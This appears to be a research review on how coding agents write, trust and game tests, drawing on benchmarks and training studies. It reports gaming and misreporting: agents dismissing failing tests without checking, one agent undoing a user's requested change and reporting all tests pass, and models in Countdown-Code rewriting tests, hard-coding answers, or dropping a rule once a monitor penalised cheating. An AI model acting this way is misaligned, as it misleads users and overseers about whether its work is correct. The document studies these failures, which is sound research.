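Across all projects, pull requests changed test code about equally often with agents (60.1 percent) and without them (59.4 percent). But within a typical project, for changes of the same size, the figures were 55.0 percent with agents and 45.8 percent without. The two comparisons differ mainly because developers used agents more in projects that test less. For example, suppose one project includes tests in 80 percent of human changes and 90 percent of agents' changes, and another in 30 and 40 percent. If three-quarters of the human changes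 are in the first project and three-quarters of the agents' changes are in the second, the pooled rates are 67.5 percent for humans and 52.5 percent for agents, even though agents include tests more often in both projects.

Among pull requests that changed tests, those with agents were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add a new test than those without, 5 to 8 points less likely to modify an existing one and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one. One plausible reason is that an agent can write a new test from the code change alone, whereas revising an old test requires working out what it was meant to check.

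Including a test doesn't guarantee that it runs the new code. Milanese and colleagues ran the whole test suite before and after each pull request in the projects they could build. The tests executed 51.3 percent of the new lines of program code in pull requests with agents and 48.1 percent in those without. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the comparison covers only pull requests that changed both tests and program code.

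In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) also looked at agents' changes that came without tests. Of 4,387 pull requests that changed program code in Java or Python, 49.6 percent also changed tests. In the merged pull requests that the researchers could build, existing tests executed 61.5 percent of the agents' new lines in Java but only 27.0 percent in Python.

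Dipongkor and colleagues then compared coverage, the share of new lines that tests execute, with and without the agents' own test changes. Those changes raised coverage in 23 of 64 Java pull requests and 136 of 605 Python ones. In many of the other Java pull requests, coverage couldn't rise because existing tests already ran every new line. That was true of only 8 percent of the Python pull requests with no gain. In about three-quarters of the Python pull requests with no gain, the agents had added tests, but these ran none of the new lines that existing tests missed. The researchers didn't establish why the added tests missed those lines.

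Error handling was the least tested part of the code. Tests never ran 81 percent of the new Python lines that catch exceptions, or 86 percent of those in Java, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. One example of this kind of code is the catch that makes the delivery script report a median of 0 when a column is missing. If an agent wrote such a catch out of habit, often no test would expose it.

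Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test checks the result, since the print statement above runs the median function just as the assertion does. But the tests that reach real projects differ greatly from the scratch files on SWE-bench. Milanese and colleagues found that only 6.4 percent of the test functions added with agents contained no explicit check of their own, compared with 10.6 percent of those added without agents. Part of that difference may be because human programmers more often put their checks in a shared helper function, which the researchers didn't count.

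The tests agents write can still be narrow. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Agents changed test files in 23 percent of their commits, compared with 13 percent of other commits. Among the commits that changed test files, 36 percent of agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26 percent of the others. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a database. It makes a test easier to write, but the test can pass even if the program fails with the real component. This is consistent with Greenblatt's impression that Opus 4.5 preferred narrow tests to running the whole program. However, Hora and Robbes pooled their projects, so some of the difference may come from which projects use agents.

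How often agents write tests also depends on the type of work and the agent. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 agent-written fixes for slow or wasteful code and found that 37 percent changed a test file. The share ranged from 29 percent for Devin to 47 percent for Copilot.

These studies can't show how often agents write tests without being asked. A developer may have requested the tests, or a reviewer may have insisted on them before merging. Hora and Robbes found their projects by looking for files set up for coding agents, which often contain standing instructions about testing. Chen and colleagues' runs come closer to showing what a model does by itself.

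### Aim, ritual or inspection

Some of the test writing on SWE-bench looks like habit. Kimi and MiniMax created test files for about 98 percent of issues, although a small fix may not need one. They may have been following the standard prompt, which recommended testing. But when the prompt told them not to create test files, Kimi still did so on 151 of the 500 issues and DeepSeek on 73, as one would expect if test writing were a habit.

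Kimi tended to ignore the instruction on harder issues. With the standard prompt, it had resolved 68 percent of the issues on which it later stopped writing test files, but only 53 percent of those on which it kept writing them. A model aiming for correct code might keep writing tests when it was unsure of its fix. Harder issues may also take more steps, which would give a habit of writing tests more chances to reappear. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek, at 63 and 59 percent.

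Claude wrote unit tests for Ma and colleagues' data table only when it had no oracle, which also suggests that models can write tests in response to need. But the instructions differed too, so Claude could instead have been following a routine triggered by some cue in the prompt.

The files models write on SWE-bench are little evidence that they write tests to impress a grader. Hidden tests score the patch, so a scratch file doesn't improve the score unless it helps the agent find the right fix, and a page of printed values is unlikely to impress a reviewer. The tests in merged pull requests would fit that explanation better, since reviewers can see them and nearly all contain checks. But a programmer who wanted the code to stay correct would also leave checks for whoever changes it next.

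Printing a value to see what a program does is compatible with all three views, because it can help a model write correct code or get a passing grade, and a model may also do it out of routine. Counting test files can't distinguish between these explanations. Chen and colleagues propose tracing which test outputs lead an agent to change its diagnosis or its next edit. A test helped if the agent printed a wrong median and then repaired the function, but an agent that regularly prints wrong values and submits the code unchanged is probably writing tests out of routine.

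## Whether models trust their own tests, and whether they should

When an agent has no outside tests, it often uses its own tests to decide when to stop. How much it should trust them depends on how often they pass when the code is wrong.

### What a green result is worth

*FeatureArc*, a benchmark from Tencent, asks agents to develop 73 software features in 2 to 10 stages each, for 263 stages in total. At every stage the agent receives a specification of the new behaviour, including the names and error messages that other code will rely on. It works in one continuous session, has four hours per stage and can run any checks it likes. Hidden tests score each stage, but the agent never learns the result, and the next stage starts from the code it left behind. Ten agents attempted every feature, for a total of 2,630 stages.

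The agents passed the hidden tests of new behaviour in 50.4 percent of stages. Their last self-test passed in 73.8 percent of stages, and they passed the hidden tests in 52.7 percent of those, only 2.3 points above the overall rate.

The counts below follow from the published percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

| Last self-test | Stages that passed | Stages that failed |
|---|---|---|
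| Green | 1,023 (77%) | 918 (70%) |
| Red | 166 (13%) | 201 (15%) |
| No test or no clear result | 137 (10%) | 185 (14%) |
| Total | 1,326 | 1,304 |

The likelihood ratio of a green result is the share of working stages that end green divided by the share of failing stages that do:

P(green | passed) / P(green | failed) = 0.771 / 0.704 ≈ 1.10

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A coin flip has a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The odds of success start at 1,326 to 1,304, or 1.02, and a green result raises them to 1.11, equivalent to the 52.7 percent above. A red result has a ratio of about 0.81, so it lowers the odds by about a fifth.

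Task difficulty doesn't explain this. When *FeatureArc* compared agents on the same stage, 52.9 percent of those that ended green passed, against 47.9 percent of those that ended red. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, the pass rates were nearly equal, at 68.6 percent after green and 68.1 percent after red.

One reason for the low ratio is that agents tend to keep working until their tests pass. If an agent always did so, every stage would end green and the ratio would be exactly 1, even if the tests had exposed a dozen faults along the way. Gemini 3.8 Flash comes close, ending 97.3 percent of its stages green. It passed 49.6 percent of those stages, compared with 49.4 percent of all its stages. The ratio therefore shows how little we can learn about the finished code from a final green result, but testing may still have helped during the work.

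A second benchmark, with easier tasks, gave a similar result. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) uses 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Ten agents worked through each chain, each building on its own earlier code. They started every request in a fresh conversation and never saw the hidden tests or their results. The agents ran tests before 97 percent of submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3 percent failed the request's hidden tests, compared with 8.6 percent of all submissions. The likelihood ratio is about 1.04, so a passing run was very weak evidence that a submission would pass the hidden tests.

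Hidden tests can be wrong, and when they are, a pass on the model's own tests may deserve more trust than the score suggests. A language model that re-examined doubtful cases in this benchmark attributed 795 of 4,787 failed requests, only about one in six, to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it.

### Stopping on green and explaining away red

Agents treat the two results very differently, although neither is very informative. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with a failing self-test. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. Agents could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but they did so for only 23 of the 321 claims.

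Some of these dismissals must have been right, since 45 percent of the stages that ended with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests of new behaviour. Self-tests also often fail because the tests themselves are wrong. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from specifications alone and ran the suites on the developers' correct code. Depending on the model, only 30 to 56 percent of the suites passed.

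In an experiment in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), a builder agent had a good reason to dismiss failing tests. The builder wrote a program, and another agent wrote tests for it and reported the failures back. A bug in the researchers' software ran some of the tests without the inputs they needed, so these failed on every program. In one case the builder worked out what had gone wrong, explained it and left its program, which was correct, unchanged.

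A model can also do damage by acting on failing tests that it should have ignored. In one of the BOBA chains, the user asked for a program to stop printing a colon after the name of a named block, but the project's old tests still expected the colon. Two requests later, Claude Fable 5 had to add an unrelated function and saw those tests fail. It confirmed that they had also failed on the code it had received. It then put the colon back, undoing what the user had asked for, reported "All 87 tests pass" and submitted.

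Still, the fact that a test was already failing is a poor excuse in a long project, because the code at the start of a later stage includes the agent's own earlier work. Agents also submitted work after seeing relevant failures. Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 requests that five models had wrongly submitted as complete. In at least 43, the agent's own test output named a test that later failed in the hidden grading, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure.

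### Errors that stay in the code

Wrongly trusting a passing self-test matters more when later work builds on the code. In *FeatureArc*, agents passed the new tests in 70.2 percent of stages that followed a success but in only 22.6 percent of those that followed a failure. When the agent's own test passed, these rates were barely higher, at 71.3 and 24.5 percent. Knowing whether the previous stage had worked would have helped the agent predict the outcome far more than its own test did.

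In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Three language models judged this by majority vote, and a human reviewer agreed with them on 56 of 60 sampled stages. The agents also did little more testing after a failure than after a success. For Opus 5.5, testing made up 15.0 percent of tool calls in one case and 15.3 percent in the other. The best agent passed 83.6 percent of the first stages but completed 49.3 percent of the features.

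Cuadron and Gupta report an even steeper fall. Their agents completed 95 percent of requests given separately, but only 51 percent of chains of 20. Compounding explains much of the drop. If each request independently had a 95 percent chance of success, an agent would get through all 20 without a mistake only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰), close to the actual 39 percent. The 51 percent figure is higher because it is based only on the final code, so it includes chains in which the agent repaired its earlier mistakes.

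Mistakes also make later requests harder. To separate this effect from the difficulty of the requests, the researchers gave three models the same request on two versions of the code, one containing the model's own undetected mistake and one written by the project's developers. Kimi K3 failed 25.0 percent of requests on the faulty code and 5.6 percent on the developers' code. The figures were 28.5 and 13.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and 21.8 and 13.1 percent for Fable 5, though Fable 5's difference could be due to chance. The problem was the mistakes rather than the fact that agents had written the code, since agents did only about one percentage point worse on their own code than on the developers' when the earlier code had passed its hidden tests.

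An outside check recovered part of the loss. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed it one attempt at repair. The share of chains completed rose from 51 to 59 percent. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models and was statistically clear for seven of them. But the repairs also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 points.

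Outside tests also helped when they covered only old behaviour. In another experiment, agents worked on a new request with or without the developers' tests for earlier requests in the repository. The tests for the new request were always hidden. Seeing the old tests raised success on the new request by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Without them, these models succeeded about 94 percent of the time, so the old tests removed more than half of their failures. The agents learned from the old tests when an edit had broken something, and which names and conventions the hidden tests assumed. Technical problems made the results for two other models unusable.

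### Tests that share the program's mistake

A test can aim at exactly the right requirement and still expect the wrong answer. Suppose a model believes that a median function should discard repeated values. It reads the requirement, decides to test a list with repeats and writes:

```
assert median([5, 5, 5, 1, 2]) == 2
```

The faulty function returns 2, so the test passes. The model tested the case most likely to expose the fault, but the expected answer came from the same misunderstanding as the code. More tests of this sort won't help if every expected answer comes from that misunderstanding.

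*FeatureArc* separates these two properties by recording which requirements a self-test exercises, regardless of the answers the test expects. In 68.4 percent of stages, the agents' self-tests covered every requirement in the specification. Those stages passed the hidden tests 54.9 percent of the time, compared with 42.1 percent for stages with partial coverage. Wider coverage predicted success on the hidden tests better than passing self-tests did, but 45 percent of the fully covered stages still failed.

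Inherited errors explain many of these failures, but not all. In 239 stages, the agent started from code that had passed so far, covered every requirement and finished with its own tests passing, yet failed the hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4 percent of these failures, and a missed case or unfinished part caused 24.3 percent. One of the researchers examined the first failed expectation in each of 60 such stages. The agent could have known about all 60, since the specifications stated 34 outright and implied 12, and the other 14 followed from the existing code.

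An agent's own tests can easily miss a stated requirement, such as the name of a function. If the specification asks for a function called `median_time` and the agent writes `get_median`, its tests will call `get_median` and pass, but any other program that follows the specification will fail to find the function. In about 17 percent of failed stages, the hidden tests couldn't compile because of something the agent had done, most often a mismatch of this general kind. Three-quarters of the missing names appeared in the current specification or an earlier one.

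This is confirmatory self-testing, in which the model tries only cases its assumption already allows for. Yin, Chen and colleagues found it in a related task in *VerifierBench* (2026). They asked models to write verifiers, programs that should accept every valid solution to a task and reject every invalid one. Models could try their verifiers on solutions they had made up before submitting them. Across 19 models, the verifiers rejected 79 to 96 percent of invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of valid ones.

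In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a verifier for a task about cancelling bookings. The verifier required the raw text of each tool call to be in JSON. The model's self-test supplied calls that were already converted into structured data, so it never ran that check. The finished verifier rejected all seven valid solutions in the hidden set, while a version the model wrote in a different scaffold accepted all seven.

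A list of permitted tools caused a similar failure for GPT-6 Astra in a task about a credit-card application. The list left out a harmless query that the task allowed. When the model wrote a valid solution to try on its verifier, it left out the same query, so the trial could not expose the gap. The trial failed anyway because the model had no test runs left. The model acknowledged that it had never seen the verifier accept a complete valid solution, but still submitted it. The verifier rejected all nine valid solutions in the hidden set.

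These verifiers were too strict and the self-tests in *FeatureArc* were too lenient, but both errors can have the same cause. A test written around its author's idea of a solution will reject other people's correct programs and accept the author's own wrong one. That would also explain why so many of the suites in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment failed on the developers' correct code.

### When the code is right and the tests are silent

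Weak self-tests don't always mean bad code. Sion and April asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to build three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, each with ten precise requirements. The model built each service five times, and all 15 programs passed every hidden test.

To measure how many faults the model's own tests would catch, the researchers planted 46 faults, one at a time, in correct reference programs. The builder's tests detected 85.1 percent. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the builder's work, wrote tests from the specification and added more after reading the code, and its tests detected 95.4 percent. GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, did no better than the builder's own tests, though one pair of models isn't enough to tell whether mixing providers helps in general.

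The builder's tests often missed faults that the researchers planted in code the builder had written correctly. For example, a payment service can attach a key to each request, so that it recognises a repeated request and doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification tied the key to the user, not to one login session. The builder implemented this correctly in every run but never tested it, so when the researchers tied the key to the session instead, all of the builder's tests still passed. The builder's own program didn't have this fault, but someone who changed the code later could introduce it without failing a test.

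On these planted faults, a passing result was much stronger evidence of correctness than in *FeatureArc*. Valid tests always pass the correct program and pass a faulty one about 14.9 percent of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.149, or about 6.7. Some of the difference is because the services were small and the specifications precise. The builder also couldn't keep editing the faulty programs until its tests passed. Most importantly, a planted fault contradicts what the builder meant to write, so tests based on the same intention can catch it, whereas a builder's own misunderstanding affects both the program and the tests. Self-tests should therefore be better at catching slips and later damage than at catching a misread request.

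A fresh reader doesn't necessarily solve the second problem. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge finished programs, half of them correct, and let them write and run tests. The models were right 53 percent of the time. Seven of them accepted at least 77 percent of the wrong programs, while the three GPT models rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. Those three accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong programs but only 37 to 52 percent of other models', even though the researchers had removed anything that identified the author. A model that interpreted the request the same way when writing and when judging would produce this pattern. The wrong programs were also hard to detect, because an agent had already submitted each one as complete, so most of the obvious mistakes were gone.

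### A missing aim or a missing ability

An agent that submits faulty code with a passing test may be checking less carefully than it could, or it may be unable to find the fault. The repair experiments give some idea of how common each case is. When Cuadron and Gupta told five models only that a submission had failed, the models repaired 29 to 45 percent of the mistakes in one attempt, so they evidently could have found those faults before submitting. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the message for up to eight rounds, and more than 40 percent of the mistakes remained. The models probably lacked the ability to find those, since they still failed after being told repeatedly that the code was wrong.

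A model that fixes a mistake after one message may still have been trying to write correct code, because the message provided new information that a fault existed. Stopping early out of misplaced confidence is a failure of ability, even if it looks like indifference. In the BOBA chains, about 11 submissions in 12 were fine, so a careful programmer might also have stopped. In *FeatureArc*, about half of the stages failed, so another look would have been well worth the effort, but only an agent that knew its own failure rate would realise this.

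In *FeatureArc*, agents noticed an earlier error in only 50 stages, but they repaired it in 34 of those. A model that aims to write correct code would repair the errors it notices, though these may also be the easiest to repair.

Some failures come from missing information. In 38.5 percent of first failures in the BOBA chains, the new request worked but earlier behaviour broke. The agents had no memory of the earlier requests and couldn't see the tests for them. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve. It found that the relevant functions had appeared only in the latest commit, wrongly concluded that nothing depended on how they worked, and redesigned them. The search is consistent with trying to write correct code. Missing information explains less in *FeatureArc*, where the agents had received the earlier specifications in the same session.

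The unchecked dismissals are harder to attribute to a lack of ability. Running one test on the old code takes a few commands, as Fable 5 showed with the missing colon. An error message can sometimes show whether the change caused a failure without a rerun, but probably not in nearly 300 cases. Habit is a better explanation, and ordinary training could produce it. A test that fails both before and after the change is neither fail-to-pass nor pass-to-pass, so a model loses no reward by ignoring it. If most of the failures a model can't explain are of this kind, calling them unrelated will usually work, and the model could learn to do so without checking.

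These results don't help distinguish models that aim to write correct code from models that aim to satisfy a grader. In the BOBA chains, the agents were told that someone would verify their work after submission, so a model that only wanted to pass had the same reason as a conscientious one to work out the expected answers independently and to investigate a failing test.

To test whether an agent misses faults because it doesn't look for them or because it can't find them, researchers could tell it its own record before it starts, for example that half of the stages that pass its own tests are wrong. If it then worked out the expected answers again from the specification and found more faults, its earlier carelessness would look like overconfidence. If it did this and still found no more faults, it would lack the ability. If it acknowledged the figure but ran the same tests as before and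 stopped when they passed, its behavior would look much more like habit.

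## How much of the behaviour comes from test-based reward

An agent that dismisses failing tests without checking them may have learned this from test-based reward or from another part of its training. Commercial coding models first learn to predict text, including a lot of human-written code. Their developers then train them on demonstrations of good work, people's preferences between answers, and scores from model graders, which are language models that apply written rubrics.

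Any of these could explain much of what models do without tests. Human programmers print values to see what a program does, catch exceptions too broadly and neglect to test error handling, so a model that only imitated them would do the same. An overconfident final message could come from training on human preferences for confident answers. The source of good behaviour is equally hard to identify. When Fable 5.1 noticed that Home Assistant's file server bypassed the login check, it may have been drawing on security advice in its training data.

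*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey, finds that rewards based on running code still dominate published research, while rewards based on preferences are growing fastest. One method in the survey makes the preference reward depend on whether the code ran successfully, so the effects of tests and preferences can't be measured separately in a model trained that way.

### Who gets the credit for good design

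A programmer who uses GPT-5.6 Sol almost daily has argued that its skill extends well beyond what tests measure. The programmer often discusses software design questions with Sol, such as how to divide a program into parts, and finds it better at this than its predecessors, even though these questions have no set answer to grade against. The main difference between the models is reportedly more reinforcement learning on more varied tasks. The programmer concludes that the skill carried over from graded tasks to ungraded ones, but that the cheating seen in evaluations did not.

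Schoen, the co-author of the metagaming research, replies that developers probably reward good design directly. Having models grade work against rubrics written by other models seems to be standard practice, and Schoen would be surprised if no lab used it for design. The programmer agrees that this kind of grading is common and says the argument was about reinforcement learning on outcomes in general, regardless of what assigns the score. That concession removes much of the disagreement, but it also means that Sol's design skill is no longer evidence about tests in particular.

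Schoen also suggests that large artificial coding tasks probably require better design. If so, tests could reward good design without measuring it, because a badly organised program is harder to finish and more likely to fail. Test-based reward would then account for some of the good design in models' code.

To show that tests alone explain the improvement, the programmer would need a model that was trained further on tests, with no grader judging design, and then gave better design advice according to experienced programmers. Schoen would need to show that developers used design rubrics and that Sol's improvement shrinks without them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the mix of rewards they use to train their models, so outsiders can't check either claim.

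Public research on rubrics doesn't establish how much of the behaviour comes from test-based reward. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, found no well-documented study that used a reward model for readability or maintainability in reinforcement learning and then measured those qualities independently. The review also describes two cases in which quality was the only thing rewarded. In one, the model scored well by producing empty code or comments. In the other, models learned that writing no code is always "secure". A reward for design therefore probably needs tests alongside it, which makes the effects of the two even harder to separate.

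People have equally thin evidence when they blame test-based reward. Another programmer gave Sol and Claude Opus 5 the same open-ended tasks, with instructions to research the topic and work iteratively. Sol skipped much of the research and iteration and marked its work as finished after about 30 minutes, compared with 90 for Opus. The programmer suspected that a hastily designed test-based reward was the cause, but admitted that Opus might just be better at following those instructions.

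### Cheating in Countdown-Code

Researchers can control the training themselves when they use smaller models. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It earns the proxy reward if the test it returns passes. A separate check, not used in training, records the true reward, which depends on whether the model solved the original puzzle.

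One model had to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. When it failed, it changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. This answer passes the test and earns the proxy reward, but not the true reward.

When the researchers applied reinforcement learning with test-based reward directly to eight open-weight models, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, although they could have used the same loophole.

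The researchers then tried fine-tuning the models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept only examples that passed the test, but about 1.2 percent of these had passed by cheating. After the fine-tuning, several models that had not learned to exploit the loophole before began to do so within 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated in 96 percent of attempts, and its true reward collapsed. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated.

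When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles. The reward was the same in both runs, so the examples caused the difference in cheating. But the fine-tuned models almost never cheated before reinforcement learning, so the examples had little effect without the reward. Because the cheating depended on both, it makes little sense to ask what share came from each.

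Khalifa and colleagues also tested three of the trained models on ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, and on harder ones from LeetCode, a site for interview practice. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. A language model then checked the solutions that passed the visible tests for cheating, such as returning the expected answers without computing them.

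| Model | HumanEval, earlier stage | HumanEval, after reinforcement learning | LeetCode, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (original model) | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% (original model) | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after fine-tuning) | 17% | 10% |

The judge's labels matched human labels 75 to 96 percent of the time on HumanEval, depending on the model. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the increases are large.

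The models had learned to cheat by rewriting the test, but on HumanEval they cheated by hard-coding answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the proxy. The change in method fits a general aim of satisfying the grader better than a fixed habit of editing one file. But the HumanEval prompt kept the two-file layout and again told the model that only passing would earn a reward, so a looser habit cued by that layout could also explain the change. Because tests were always in view, the experiment shows only that cheating carries over to new problems with tests, not what these models would do for a user who supplies none.

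### Mistakes that predate the training

Weak tests also reward honest mistakes, such as the median function that discards repeated values. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this makes a model's code worse. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems, five times with the original tests (about three per problem) and five times with about 105 generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang had fixed the main analysis in advance.

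The models trained on strict tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than the other set on new problems, as measured by the stricter kind of test (90 percent confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). Both sets improved on the original model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on problems of the same kind and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on an extended version of HumanEval. Because these gains were small, a true gap of 0.7 points, which the interval allows, would be a sizeable part of the benefit. Wang and colleagues, who trained a much larger model, concluded from their own comparison that better tests improve training.

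The weak tests rewarded some wrong code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests and judged about 48 percent to be wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the stricter tests. In about 12 percent of the groups where at least one attempt passed the weak tests, every attempt that passed them failed the stricter tests, so all the positive advantage went to suspect programs.

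Yet such programs didn't become more common among the rewarded ones during training. The models already made the same mistakes before it. Zhang looked at 11 problems where a particular wrong answer kept earning reward. On nine of them, that answer was at least as common before training as after, judging by the original models' programs that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, trained for twice as long, and found no increase there either, although a moderate rise could easily have gone undetected in one of them.

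So a test-trained model that discards repeated values may have made that mistake before the training, and the tests didn't correct it. But Zhang's models were tiny and trained only briefly, and a frontier model trained for far longer has more opportunity to learn which mistakes its tests don't catch.

### Self-tests before and after training

Few studies track the tests an agent writes during training. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) did so in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, using Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned it on selected records of its own repair attempts, then applied reinforcement learning in which the agent had to submit both a patch and a test. Most of the reward was for a correct patch, but some was for a test that rejected wrong patches, including deliberately damaged versions of the agent's own.

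The researchers measured the agent's tests separately from its patches by running the tests on a fixed collection of correct and incorrect repairs. The tests rejected 73.0 percent of the incorrect repairs after fine-tuning and 87.4 percent after reinforcement learning. They also accepted more of the correct ones, so they hadn't just become stricter. Precision, the share of accepted repairs that were correct, rose from 26.8 to 41.7 percent, which means most accepted repairs were still wrong.

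A version trained only on whether the patch was correct improved roughly a third as much at telling right from wrong repairs as one rewarded directly for its tests. The ordinary test-based reward thus improved the agent's self-tests somewhat without ever scoring them, presumably because better tests help an agent find a correct patch. But rewarding only the patch gives a model limited incentive to learn to write tests that catch its own mistakes, which may partly explain why a passing self-test was such weak evidence of correct code in *FeatureArc*.

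The agent's success rate also rose. On 270 issues kept out of training, it initially resolved 31.9 percent at the first attempt, then 35.2 percent after fine-tuning and 43.0 percent after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone raised the rate to only 35.9 percent. As in Countdown-Code, the effect of the reward depended heavily on what the model had learned beforehand.

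Mohsin and colleagues asked for a test every time, so these results concern the quality of tests, not whether an agent checks its work unprompted. How often the model reproduced the bug before editing is a closer measure of unprompted checking. The original model did this in 94.4 percent of its runs and the fine-tuned one in 92.1 percent, though the rate rose on four other benchmarks. The model therefore did most of this checking before the fine-tuning. The checking may still come from test-based reward, because the original model was Qwen3-Coder, whose developers had already used test results in its reinforcement learning.

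### Replacing the tests with a judge

Another way to isolate the effect of tests is to train the same model with a different reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that reads the full record of an agent's work and estimates the chance that the patch is correct, without running any code. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter agent with rewards from tests, from the reward model, or from both. When both were used, the reward was the reward model's score plus 1 for a patch that passed the tests, and the score alone for a finished patch that failed.

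| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Judge only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Tests and judge | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Poorly calibrated judge | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

The first two benchmarks consist of issues in software projects, and the third of command-line tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of issues resolved was 54.8 percent with the combined reward and 51.8 percent with tests alone.

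The agent trained with the judge completed about as many tasks as the one trained with tests. However, the judge was itself trained on at most about 100,000 records that Shum and colleagues labelled by running tests, so its standard for a correct patch also came from tests. The result therefore doesn't show that running tests is unnecessary. The comparison also measured only task completion, not whether the agent trained with the judge wrote more maintainable code, handled more unusual inputs or checked its work more often.

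### Taking the tests away afterwards

The most direct evidence would come from training copies of one model with different rewards and then giving them all the same work without tests. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) removed the tests from the descriptions of competitive-programming problems, and the model did notably worse. Using the tests to filter its finished solutions recovered much of the loss. But the paper removed the tests from the descriptions during training as well as afterwards, and it did not vary the reward.

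*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering this question. The researchers took a copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the same slightly contaminated examples, trained it on the Countdown-Code puzzles, and then gave it the puzzles with no test file or solution file. With the ordinary proxy reward, two of three training runs collapsed, and the average share of puzzles solved without tests fell far below its starting level. The models had learned to replace the test with one that always passed, which doesn't work when there is no test to replace.

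Ward and colleagues also trained a version that avoided this outcome. They gave the model two sets of extra neurons. When a monitor caught the model replacing the test, training on that attempt changed only one set, which they deleted at the end. They mixed in LeetCode problems that offered no way to cheat. The resulting model solved about 16 percentage points more of the test-free puzzles than the starting model and almost never cheated. Training on the LeetCode problems alone had helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from training on the puzzles with the same flawed reward.

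In another variant, training always changed both sets of neurons, and the researchers again deleted one set. This model did about as well on the test-free puzzles, but it still cheated in roughly 22 percent of attempts when it had a test to edit. A model that exploits tests can thus still do honest, competent work when there are none, so a high rate of cheating on benchmarks is a poor predictor of how well the model will work for a user without tests.

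The researchers also changed the reward to penalise cheating that the monitor could detect. The model then stopped replacing the whole test, but in about 26 percent of attempts it removed the rule that each number may be used only once.

Each of these puzzles has one short answer, so they can't show whether a model leaves out features, handles errors poorly or fails to test its own code. No published study of ordinary programming seems to have varied only the training reward and then evaluated the models without tests, though an unpublished one may exist.

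## Whether behaviour without tests can show what a model aims at

Even an experiment that varied only the training reward would be hard to interpret, because a model that aims at correct code and a model that aims to pass tests can write the same program. If the programs that passed in training were exactly the correct ones, success in training fits both aims equally well, and more successes of the same kind would not show which aim the model has.

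In real training, working and passing don't always coincide, since tests pass some wrong programs and reject some correct ones. But a model that mistakes its faulty median function for a working one can't detect that the function is an exception when it passes, so working and passing may still seem to coincide from the model's perspective.

### Dogs, foxes and quaddition

Philosophers have a general version of this puzzle, which asks what makes a mental state about one thing and not about another that usually accompanies it. Some hold that a thought is about whatever causes it, so a thought caused by dogs is about dogs. But a fox in poor light can cause the same thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form, the "disjunction problem", in 1984. Someone who has the thought on seeing a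 fox is mistaken if it means "dog" but right if it means "dog or fox", and the causes alone don't favour either meaning.

If no test in training contained a repeated value, the same doubt arises about the internal state that leads a model to stop working on a median function. Suppose the model stops at a faulty version that discards repeats. The model is wrong if the state means "this works", but not if it means "this works, or fails only on repeated values".

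Saul Kripke raised a related problem about rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic claims that by "plus" they have always meant "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

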